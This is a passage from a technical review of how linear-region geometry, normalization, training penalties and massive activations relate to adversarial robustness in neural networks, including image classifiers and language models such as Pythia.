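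Given this equivalence, one could test the effect of normalization by training a network with batch normalization until its accuracy levels off, folding the normalization into the weights, and continuing training without it. The switch itself would not change the function. If local complexity then fell and adversarial accuracy rose, while an otherwise identical network that kept its normalization showed neither change, normalization would have been preventing both. Removing the centering but keeping the division by s would test more directly whether the position of the boundaries is responsible.

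Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset and found that local complexity around test images kept rising, with no sign of region migration. They don't show adversarial accuracy, so this run can't count as a failure of delayed robustness. They also don show a matching run without batch normalization, which may not be the only reason for the continuing rise. Networks of this size usually don't fit all of ImageNet, so training may have ended before the point where local complexity would fall.

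### Counting regions with and without batch normalization

Qi and colleagues add two results that explain why batch normalization might block region migration. Without it, a layer can move its boundaries out of a given area around the center of the data by changing only its biases, whatever its weights are. Batch normalization removes the effect of the biases. If |β| < |γ|, a neuron's boundary passes through every box that is centered on the batch mean and contains the whole batch, apart from a small correction for the constant in the denominator. To move its boundaries out, the layer has to learn larger shifts or change the directions of its weights.

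They then trained networks with one hidden layer on three two-dimensional datasets of 200 points each, and computed the exact number of linear regions in a square around the center of the data. After 100 passes, networks with batch normalization had between 1.5 and 3.4 times as many regions as those without it. The largest absolute difference was for 128 neurons on a dataset with five classes, where the average count was 6,552 with batch normalization and 2,238 without.

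Most of the extra regions came from extra crossings between boundaries inside the square. When no three lines meet in a point, n lines that enter the square and cross at k points inside it divide it into 1 + n + k regions. A layer of 128 neurons has at most 128 lines, so extra lines can account for at most 128 of the 4,314 additional regions, or 3%. The sign-change count would not reflect the extra crossings, because two boundaries that enter a neighborhood add two to the count whether or not they cross there.

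The two measures can disagree even more at the start of training. With β = 0, the boundaries of all 128 neurons pass through the batch mean. A sign-change count there would be close to its maximum if the neighborhood had enough corners, but the lines divide the square into only 256 regions, while 128 lines can form up to 8,257.

These experiments cover only a very early part of training. With 200 points in batches of 64, 100 passes make 400 updates. Adam changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update, which was 0.0001, so each shift β could have grown to only about 0.04. The boundaries could hardly have moved away from the batch mean. The counts therefore mainly show the effect of centering on a barely trained network, and learned shifts would take much longer to move the boundaries in the proposed way.

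Networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet also had more boundaries near the batch center with batch normalization. Qi and colleagues do not prove that training must produce this pattern, because that would require a theory of how β/γ changes during training. They report on how the regions are arranged but not on robustness.

### Why layer normalization is different

Transformers usually use layer normalization, which standardizes the values within a single example, whereas batch normalization standardizes each neuron over many examples. This can change where the boundaries fall. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their values for three examples are (2, −2), (3, −3) and (4, −4). Batch normalization turns the first neuron's values into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so its boundary runs through the middle example. Layer normalization turns each pair into (1, −1), so the first neuron is on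 and the second is off for all three examples, and no boundary lies between them.

In the transformers that Fahradyan and colleagues trained, layer normalization comes before the weights and biases of each fully connected block, so the biases can still move the boundaries away from the data. The researchers kept layer normalization in their vision transformers, their GPT model and the Pythia models, and found that it does not prevent delayed robustness.

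They did not train the same networks without it, so it may still slow or weaken the effect. The attacks on their vision transformers were also very small, at ε = 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the language models, they left out Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, so the evidence that robustness appears at all is somewhat weaker for these models than for the image models.

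### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared four such methods with three supervised ones over 100 passes through the training data, counting regions on planes through three images. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80.1%. SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods, had about a tenth as many regions (8,080) and an accuracy of 75.7%.

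The pattern has exceptions. On MNIST, the self-supervised method MoCo had 8,731 regions and an accuracy of 66.4%, while a supervised method that pulls images of the same class together had 7,365 regions and an accuracy of 85.3%. During training, region counts for the supervised networks rose quickly in the first ten passes through the training data and declined slightly from about the twentieth. Counts for SimCLR and MoCo rose throughout. Counts for SimSiam and BYOL, which do not compare different images with one another, rose a little and then slowly fell as regions merged.

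Muthivhi and van Zyl did not measure robustness. They describe a low region count as desirable because earlier work connects it with robustness and generalization, but in their own experiments the count also fell when training failed. When they removed a component that keeps SimSiam stable, the network collapsed, giving nearly the same output for every image. Within about 150 steps, only about 5% of its original regions remained.

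A fully collapsed network is extremely simple near the data. A classifier built on its outputs would assign every image to the same class, and no attack could change its answer. With ten equally common classes, its ordinary and adversarial accuracy would both be 10%. So a network can have low complexity, and even no gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy, because its output doesn't depend on the input. Local complexity is a useful sign of robustness only among accurate networks.

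### Pulling boundaries toward the data

Moving the boundaries directly would test the link better than changing the batch size or the number of images. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) come close to doing this in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, but their goal is to create more linear regions near the data early in training, so that the network can fit complicated functions sooner. They add a penalty to the training loss that is strongest at the start and fades as training continues. For each layer, the penalty is the length of the pre-activation vector divided by its number of entries, averaged over the batch.

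The penalty is based on the formula for the distance from an input to a neuron's boundary inside a linear region, |z|/‖∇z‖, where z is the neuron's pre-activation. Reducing |z| brings the boundary closer if the gradient stays the same. But training can also lower the penalty by scaling down the network's weights and biases, which shrinks z and its gradient together and leaves the boundary where it was.

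Wei and colleagues counted the regions exactly for two networks on two-dimensional toy data, one with five hidden layers and a smaller one with residual connections. In practice, the penalty increased the number of regions in both, with and without batch normalization, so batch normalization had not already brought the number to its maximum.

The ImageNet experiments tested the penalty on three convolutional networks (VGG-19 and two ResNets) and a vision transformer. With the penalty, accuracy was higher early in training and about the same or slightly higher at the end. The experiments didn't include adversarial attacks or region counts, so they don't establish that the faster start came from additional regions.

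Their finding that having more boundaries near the data is associated with faster early learning is compatible with delayed robustness, because local complexity also rises early in ordinary training before it falls. If boundaries near the data prevent robustness, a network trained with a penalty that does not fade should reach the same ordinary accuracy but become robust later or not at all. Testing this would require checking that the boundaries stay close to the data, since the network could satisfy the penalty by shrinking its weights. It would also require measuring adversarial accuracy with an attack that doesn't rely only on gradients.

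## Evidence from training that aims at robustness

Region seeding pulls neuron boundaries toward the data. Other training penalties push them away or make the loss smoother near the data, and researchers have measured the robustness of the resulting networks. Training with these penalties comes closer to a causal test than varying the batch size, because they are designed to change the geometry around the data. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, before researchers reported delayed robustness in ordinary training, so it was not designed to explain that effect.

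### Enlarging linear regions and margins

Croce and colleagues turned the two distances behind their single-region guarantee into a penalty: d_B, to the edge of the linear region, and d_D, the margin divided by the slope. In training, d_D counts as negative if the network misclassifies the example x. Their maximum margin regularizer (MMR) is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Each term falls to zero once its distance reaches the target. If both targets are 0.15, an example with d_B = 0.03 and d_D = 0.12 has a penalty of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. In practice, Croce and colleagues average each term over several of the nearest boundaries, so that every update moves more of them.

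They report robust accuracy as a range. The lower end is the share of images for which a verification program proves that no attack can succeed, and the upper end is the share still classified correctly under their attacks. The following results are for small convolutional networks under ℓ∞ attacks, on 1,000 test images.

| Training | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, robust (ε = 0.1) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust (ε = 2/255) |
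|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0–26.0% | 75.4% | 0–9.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 0–97.0% | 73.0% | 11.5–47.5% |
| MMR | 98.4% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 39.0–42.5% |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.8% | 96.4% | 64.6% | 45.8–52.1% |

The 94.0% for MMR on MNIST rests on proofs, so no later attack can lower it. But adversarial training alone may have produced an equally robust network that the program could not verify. To verify an image, the program must check both states of every neuron that might switch within the attack's reach, and moving the boundaries away from the image fixes most of these states in advance. In a separate MNIST experiment, verification took almost 2,000 minutes for an ordinary network and certified about 1% of the images. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

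Croce and colleagues also trained networks with the margin term alone to find out what the region term contributes. The table gives the proven lower bound and the attack's upper bound on the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network.

| Data | Hidden layers | Both terms | Margin term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69–0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
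| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

Adding the region term raised the lower bound in all six cases, while the upper bound rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Croce and colleagues conclude that good guarantees require larger regions. The two traffic-sign cases also show that the networks with larger regions were harder to fool, because the proven distance with both terms is larger than the distance at which the attack succeeded without the region term. In the other four cases the ranges between the bounds overlap, so the region term may have made the networks either harder or easier to fool.

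This comparison comes closest to testing region size on its own, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. Croce and colleagues compared networks with similar test error, which can still differ in their slopes and margins. Training can only enlarge a region by changing weights, which also determine how steep the function is. Comparing d_D between the two sets of networks would show how much of the gain on traffic signs came from slopes and margins.

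### Penalizing curvature and nonlinearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, noticed that a few passes of adversarial training made the loss much less curved around test images. They wanted to know whether the lower curvature caused the robustness or only accompanied it. So they penalized curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their penalty, CURE, is

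‖∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss, h is a step length, and z is a direction of length 1 given by the signs of the gradient at x. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points.

They motivate it by treating the loss near x as a quadratic function. Let g be the norm of the loss gradient at x, c the rise in loss that changes the predicted class, and ν the largest curvature. An attack then has to move x by at least

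(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12. So higher curvature can bring the decision boundary closer even if the loss and its slope at x stay the same.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained existing CIFAR-10 networks with CURE for 20 more passes. At ε = 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Curvature decreased throughout training with CURE while adversarial accuracy increased, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature increases robustness.

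The experiment shows that adding the penalty makes a network more robust, but the improvement could come partly from smaller loss gradients as well as from lower curvature. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the gradient at both points, since two small gradients cannot differ by much.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalize the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere within reach of the attack:

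E(x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all changes δ within ε

The full training loss is ℓ(x) + λ·E(x) + μ·|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|, where δ* is the change at which the gap is largest. The last term penalizes steepness, since a linear loss can still be steep. An attack δ can raise the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + E(x), so the loss stays low if both parts are small.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a wide residual network trained this way kept 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. The same architecture reached 49.79% with adversarial training and 50.53% with TRADES. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 47.0% with the penalty and 39.7% with adversarial training. Training on ImageNet took 7 hours with the penalty and 36 with adversarial training, because finding δ* required two gradient steps, compared with the 30 used in adversarial training.

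Both penalties held up fairly well when Croce and Hein attacked the networks again with AutoAttack.

| Penalty | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| CURE, wide network | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |

AutoAttack did not lower the published accuracy of the network from Qin and colleagues, but lowered that of every other deterministic defense tested. Gradient masking therefore explains little of these results.

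The older penalties are no longer competitive defenses, but they still matter as experiments on what makes a network robust. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, list 71.07% as the best previous AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They reached 71.70% by taking an adversarially trained network and setting small inputs to some of its layers to zero, with no further training. The network's original training had used additional, computer-generated images.

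### A linear loss is different from a network with few regions

These results don't clearly support the link between local complexity and robustness. A network with few nearby boundaries is locally linear, but both penalties act on the loss, which can be curved even where the network is linear.

Suppose the margin between two classes is 100(x − 0.5), a function with no kinks. At x = 0.51 the margin is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0.31. An attack with ε = 0.03 can lower the margin to −2, which raises the loss to 2.13, but the linear approximation at x gives a loss of only 1.12. So E(x) is about 1, which is large, even though the network's local complexity is zero.

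The zigzag function, with slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 and a kink every 0.01, has the opposite combination. Six kinks lie within 0.03 of x = 0.505, but E(x) is below 0.0001, because the function barely changes over that distance. A penalty on E(x) would leave all six kinks where they are.

CURE has a somewhat closer connection to neuron boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the class scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature inside a linear region, which is one reason they compare gradients at points a finite distance apart. The difference between these gradients reflects the slope changes at the boundaries between the two points, together with the curvature of the cross-entropy. It gives more weight to boundaries where the slope changes a lot, unlike a count of boundaries. Training can reduce the difference by making these slope changes smaller without moving any boundaries,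 so lower curvature isn't evidence of region migration.

The penalty from Qin and colleagues requires a smooth loss, so their networks use softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), instead of ReLU and have no exactly linear regions. These networks are still robust, which shows that a network can resist attacks without being exactly linear over large regions.

### Penalizing the input gradient

Patel and Montúfar's argument runs from low local complexity to a low average gradient, and from there to robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, provide evidence on the second step by penalizing the gradient of the loss at ordinary, unattacked images. They minimize

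0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is again the sum of absolute values and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to standardize the pixels. Apart from the weight of 1.2, the second term is the largest rise in loss that the gradient predicts for an ℓ∞ attack of size ε.

On ImageNet, a Swin transformer trained with this penalty kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0.00% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 77.78%, about the same as with adversarial training, and each batch took about 60% as long as in adversarial training. The improvement holds under AutoAttack, so a saturated loss probably doesn't explain it.

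However, the penalty failed in a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with smooth functions such as GELU and trained both versions the same way. The GELU version became almost as robust as it does with adversarial training. In the ReLU version, ordinary accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely rose.

They attribute the difference to the smoothness of the activation function, and the geometry of linear regions suggests how this could work. In a ReLU network, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the activation pattern at x unchanged. The penalty can therefore make the current region less steep, but its gradient contains no information about how far away or how steep the next region is. In a GELU network, each neuron's slope varies continuously with its pre-activation, so the penalty also responds to neurons that are close to switching.

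If this is right, a gentle slope at the data is enough for robustness only when the slope doesn't change abruptly nearby. Local complexity would then matter after all, since a ReLU network keeps the same slope over a greater distance when its boundaries are far from the data. One could test this by adding the region term from MMR to the gradient penalty in a ReLU network and checking whether the penalty then works.

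### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Adversarial training is expensive because every update requires a multi-step attack. A cheaper version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x))

FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack if the loss is linear throughout the attack's range. Otherwise, it may miss adversarial examples that PGD would find, so a network trained against FGSM can have low training loss without being robust.

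In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as this happened. They measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between ∇ℓ(x) and ∇ℓ(x + η), where η is random noise of up to ε per pixel. An alignment of 1 means the gradient points in the same direction throughout this range, and a value near zero means the gradients are nearly orthogonal. With ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23.

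| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Anyone who tested the network only with FGSM would have concluded that its robustness had doubled.

One earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the problem still occurred with larger attacks, with 0% robust accuracy at ε = 10/255. They also found that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When training was stopped before the collapse, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

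Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)). With it, FGSM training did not collapse at any ε they tried, up to 32/255, or when they trained for 200 passes. GradAlign depends only on the direction of the gradient, so flattening the loss alone doesn't reduce the penalty. This makes it a cleaner intervention on linearity than CURE.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* contains a similar result. Qin and colleagues trained networks against PGD with different numbers of steps and tracked the linearity error E(x). With one or two steps, the error was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0%. With four or more steps, the error was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Replacing two-step adversarial training with a penalty on E(x), also computed in two steps, gave a robust accuracy of 44.50%.

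Later methods work on the same principle. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes penalizing the linearity error at the FGSM perturbation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the training images is enough to prevent the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity, not to the greater variety of images.

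The most detailed evidence about neuron boundaries comes from a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet-18. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Its pre-activations were negative for most patches of an image, but a little noise made nearly half of them positive. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

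For a network with a single filter and equal output weights, the alignment is the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active in each case. If 4 of 100 patches are active without noise, 50 are active with it, and 2 are active in both cases, the alignment is 2/√(4·50), or about 0.14. In this network, the loss of linearity comes from neuron boundaries that the attack can reach. In the ResNet-18, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters as the cause.

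GradAlign provides good causal evidence that local linearity matters for FGSM training, where it helps by keeping the training attack effective. Ordinary training has no attack, so this evidence doesn't carry over directly to delayed robustness. Linearity alone also doesn't make a network robust. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before any training, and alignment fell gradually during multi-step PGD training, which does produce robust networks.

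### Robust overfitting in longer adversarial training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training can reduce robustness. Robust accuracy on test images peaked, usually shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, and then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. It suggests that long training does not make networks robust in general. The table shows the highest robust accuracy during training and the average over the last five passes.

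| Data | ℓ∞ limit | Best | Final | ℓ2 limit | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The decline is large enough to change the ranking of methods. Stopping ordinary PGD training at its best point gave about the same robust accuracy as TRADES, whose published result also depended on stopping early. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, weight penalties and data augmentation, but none alone did better than early stopping. Adding unlabeled images was a partial exception, since it produced better networks at some points in training.

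*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem in a newer form of training, which guards against shifts in the whole data distribution instead of separate changes to each image. It attributes the problem in this setting mainly to ignoring the statistical error of a limited training set, and proposes a correction.

The length of training can't explain why robustness rises late in one setting and falls late in the other. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting began after about 100 passes through the data, but the longest delayed-robustness runs, at about 256 passes with batches of 64, still had high adversarial accuracy at the end. An adversarially trained network also already has some robustness to lose, whereas an ordinary one starts with almost none.

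Measuring local complexity during robust overfitting would be a demanding test of the proposed link. If boundaries near an image make it easier to attack, local complexity around test images should rise as their robust accuracy falls. It could stay low around training images, where the network keeps getting more robust. If local complexity kept falling around both sets of images, a late fall would not be enough for robustness.

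The nearest available evidence concerns gradient alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with FGSM and GradAlign for more than 30 passes slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images, although catastrophic overfitting never occurred. They conclude that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting are distinct and need separate remedies. So rewarding local linearity throughout training does not prevent robust overfitting. However, GradAlign rewards linearity only around training images, and the gradients around test images may have become less aligned.

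## Very large activations as a proposed cause

Ordinary training does not penalize curvature or nearby neuron boundaries, so something else has to separate the boundaries from the data. Fahradyan and colleagues propose that a few hidden values do this by growing very large late in training. These massive activations would push the network's internal representation of an input away from the neuron boundaries and so lower local complexity (LC).

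### What massive activations are

The term "massive activations" comes from research on language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a hidden value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the values that one layer passes to the next). LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, had at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values. The largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These activations barely changed from text to text, so they act much like biases.

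Massive activations persist because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A large value that appears in an early layer stays in the representation until a later layer cancels it. Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations outside transformers, in a ResNet18 and in a fully connected network with residual connections. When they trained an eight-layer network without residual connections, large values appeared in the first layer but faded over the following ones.

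Humayun and colleagues observed region migration and delayed robustness in plain fully connected and convolutional networks, which have no residual connections to carry large activations through the whole network. Persistent large activations therefore can't be necessary for either effect.

### How one large value creates distance from a boundary

Proposition 3.1 concerns a single layer. Let x be the representation that enters the layer, x_k its massive coordinate, and x_rest the other coordinates. A neuron has weights w, split in the same way into w_k and w_rest, and a bias b. For some number η between 0 and 1, the proposition assumes that

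- the massive coordinate dominates the representation: ‖x_rest‖ < η·|x_k|
- every neuron gives that coordinate enough weight: |w_k| > η·‖w_rest‖

The proof is short.

1. The neuron's pre-activation is w_k·x_k + w_rest·x_rest + b.
2. The middle term is at most ‖w_rest‖·‖x_rest‖ in magnitude, which is less than η·‖w_rest‖·|x_k|.
3. In the worst case, the middle term and the bias both oppose the first term. The pre-activation still has a magnitude of at least |x_k|·(|w_k| − η·‖w_rest‖) − |b|.
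4. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns this into a distance from the neuron's boundary.

The distance is therefore greater than a chosen δ whenever

|x_k| > (δ·‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η·‖w_rest‖)

For a neuron with |w_k| = 0.1, ‖w_rest‖ = 1 and |b| = 0.1, the norm of all the weights is about 1.005. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the required activation is then 0.2005/0.05, or about 4. At that size, the massive coordinate contributes 0.4 to the pre-activation. The other coordinates can reduce this by at most 0.2 and the bias by another 0.1, which leaves at least 0.1.

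The requirement has to hold for every neuron in the layer, so the neuron with the least favorable weights determines how large the activation must be. Only w_k varies in the next table.

| Weight on the massive coordinate | Required activation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.06 | 20 |
| 0.051 | 200 |
| 0.05 or less | no guarantee at any size |

### From one layer to the whole network

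Theorem 3.2 extends the result to a network in which each layer computes x + ReLU(Wx + b). It follows a ball of radius δ around the input through the layers.

1. Each layer can increase the distance between two points by a factor of at most 1 + α, where α is the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. When the ball reaches layer ℓ, all its points are within (1 + α)^(ℓ−1)·δ of the representation at its center.
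2. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each layer can only add to the massive coordinate. If it starts out positive, it never shrinks.
3. Proposition 3.1 then applies at every layer, with the larger distance in place of δ. If the massive coordinate is large enough for all neurons in all layers, no neuron boundary crosses the original ball.

The required activation grows exponentially with depth. If α = 2 and the neuron from the example is in the last layer, a four-layer network needs an activation of about 56, and a twelve-layer network needs about 356,000. Even with δ = 0.005, a radius that Fahradyan and colleagues use to measure LC, a twelve-layer network needs about 18,000. The largest activations they report are about 15,000 in ResNet18, 6,000 in a small GPT model and 2,000 in a vision transformer. Real layers rarely stretch every difference by the maximum, so in practice much smaller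 activations may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The theorem also assumes the massive coordinate is in the network's input, but image pixels are never that large. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore apply the theorem from the layer where the massive activation first appears. δ then measures a distance between hidden representations instead of images, and the result doesn't cover the boundaries of earlier layers.

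### How realistic the assumptions are

Often, more than one coordinate is massive. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token of a text has two, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781. For the larger one to dominate in the sense of the theorem, η has to exceed 0.62, and every neuron's weight on it must then be more than 0.62 times the norm of that neuron's other weights. Two massive coordinates can also cancel each other in a neuron's input, as these do when the neuron's weights on them are in the ratio 781 to −1,264, however much the two are scaled up together.

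The condition on the weights is just as hard to meet. In a layer with 200 inputs and normally distributed random weights, about 48% of neurons meet it for η = 0.05, and the chance that 200 neurons all do is practically zero. Training could strengthen the relevant weights, but Fahradyan and colleagues don't report how many neurons in their trained networks meet the condition. A neuron that doesn't meet it may still have a distant boundary, so LC can fall even where the theorem doesn't apply.

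When the assumptions hold, the massive coordinate outweighs everything else, so the sign of w_k alone decides whether a neuron is on. All inputs with the same massive coordinate then share one activation pattern and one affine function. If that coordinate were the same for every image, the network could do no better than a linear classifier. In the residual MLP, Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations in the same positions for images of the same digit and in different positions for different digits. That would allow a separate affine function for each class, with the neuron boundaries between the classes, as in region migration.

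Even then, the theorem guarantees only low local complexity, not robustness. Replacing the final layer's weights with random numbers would leave every hidden neuron's boundary in place but could move the decision boundary right next to the data.

The theory also leaves out attention and normalization, which matters for transformers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that normalization before each block limits the size of its inputs, so the block never receives a value in the thousands. When a representation contains a massive activation, normalization shrinks all the other coordinates. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, m and 1, and an attack raises the second to 1.1. After root-mean-square normalization, which fixes the vector's length, the second coordinate changes by 0.014 if m = 10 but only by 0.00014 if m = 1,000.

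This shrinkage would lower the sign-change count, because the neighborhood would be tiny by the time it reached the neurons. It would also make the block less sensitive to the attack, which could improve robustness whether or not any boundaries are nearby. In a transformer, a massive activation might therefore cause both low local complexity and robustness, without one causing the other.

### The training runs

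Fahradyan and colleagues trained five networks and examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models. They tracked local complexity (LC), adversarial accuracy and the sum of the three largest activations. In every network, the sum rose as LC fell and adversarial accuracy improved.

| Network | Data | ε | Attack changes | Square Attack included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual MLP | MNIST | 0.03 | pixels | yes |
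| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | pixels | yes |
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | pixels | yes |
| ViT Small (vision transformer) | Imagenette | 0.0025 | pixels | yes |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01 | token embeddings | no |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile | 0.001 | token embeddings | no |

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack, which makes these results more trustworthy than those of the 2024 runs, most of which relied on PGD alone. But their gradient-based attacks took only 10 steps from each of five starts, and Square Attack made only 2,000 queries, while the standard set by Croce and Hein is 100 steps and 5,000 queries. They conclude that gradient masking does not explain the gains. This is plausible for the image models, especially the residual MLP, which they trained with squared error. Raising class scores past their targets does not lower that loss, so it is less likely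 to saturate. But they ran no gradient-free attack on the language models.

The perturbations are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than a tenth of the standard limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A rise in accuracy under perturbations this small shows that the decision boundary has moved a little farther from some images, which is a much weaker result than robustness at the usual limit.

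Weight decay may have affected the size of the activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with seven billion parameters, and the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1. Fahradyan and colleagues used weight decay only in their MLP runs. Repeating the runs with ordinary weight decay would show whether LC still falls as far when the activations are smaller.

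In ViT Small, the very large activations occur in the class token, the vector used for classification, while in GPT and Pythia they occur in every token. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that they occur where each network makes its predictions, since a language model predicts the next token from every position.

This explanation doesn't fit LLaMA2, where massive activations occur only at the first token and, in some versions, at punctuation and a few common words. Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. The large values in GPT and Pythia look more like outlier features. Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether models such as LLaMA2 develop delayed robustness.

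### Why the change comes early in Pythia

In Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew, local complexity fell and next-token accuracy under attack rose, all relatively early in pretraining. The other model sizes followed the same trend. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that Pythia's very large training set explains this, but that is still a hypothesis.

The digit experiments don't clearly predict what more text would do, because the effect of more data depended on whether the network could learn a rule or had to memorize random labels. Language models do both, so more text could make the change happen earlier or later. Pythia also differs from the smaller networks in size and training procedure.

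The way massive activations grow suggests another possible reason. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. Massive activations were absent at the start. In the middle layers, the ratio rose roughly logarithmically until training ended at step 143,000. Logarithmic growth is fastest at the beginning, so any effect of these activations should be strongest early in training.

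In the first few and last few layers, the ratio peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. If massive activations control LC, the count in these layers should stop falling after the peak and perhaps rise again, while the count in the middle layers keeps falling. Fahradyan and colleagues report only the total over all layers, so counting each layer separately would help test their explanation.

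### Embedding attacks are not text attacks

Like the attack in the 2024 Shakespeare run, the attacks on GPT and Pythia change token embeddings, which someone who types a prompt can't do. For this reason, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) does not present its training on perturbed embeddings as a defense. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbations changed the embeddings noticeably, but the nearest token in the vocabulary stayed the same in every case. Replacing a word usually moves an embedding much farther, so robustness to embedding attacks is weak evidence of robustness to misleading prompts.

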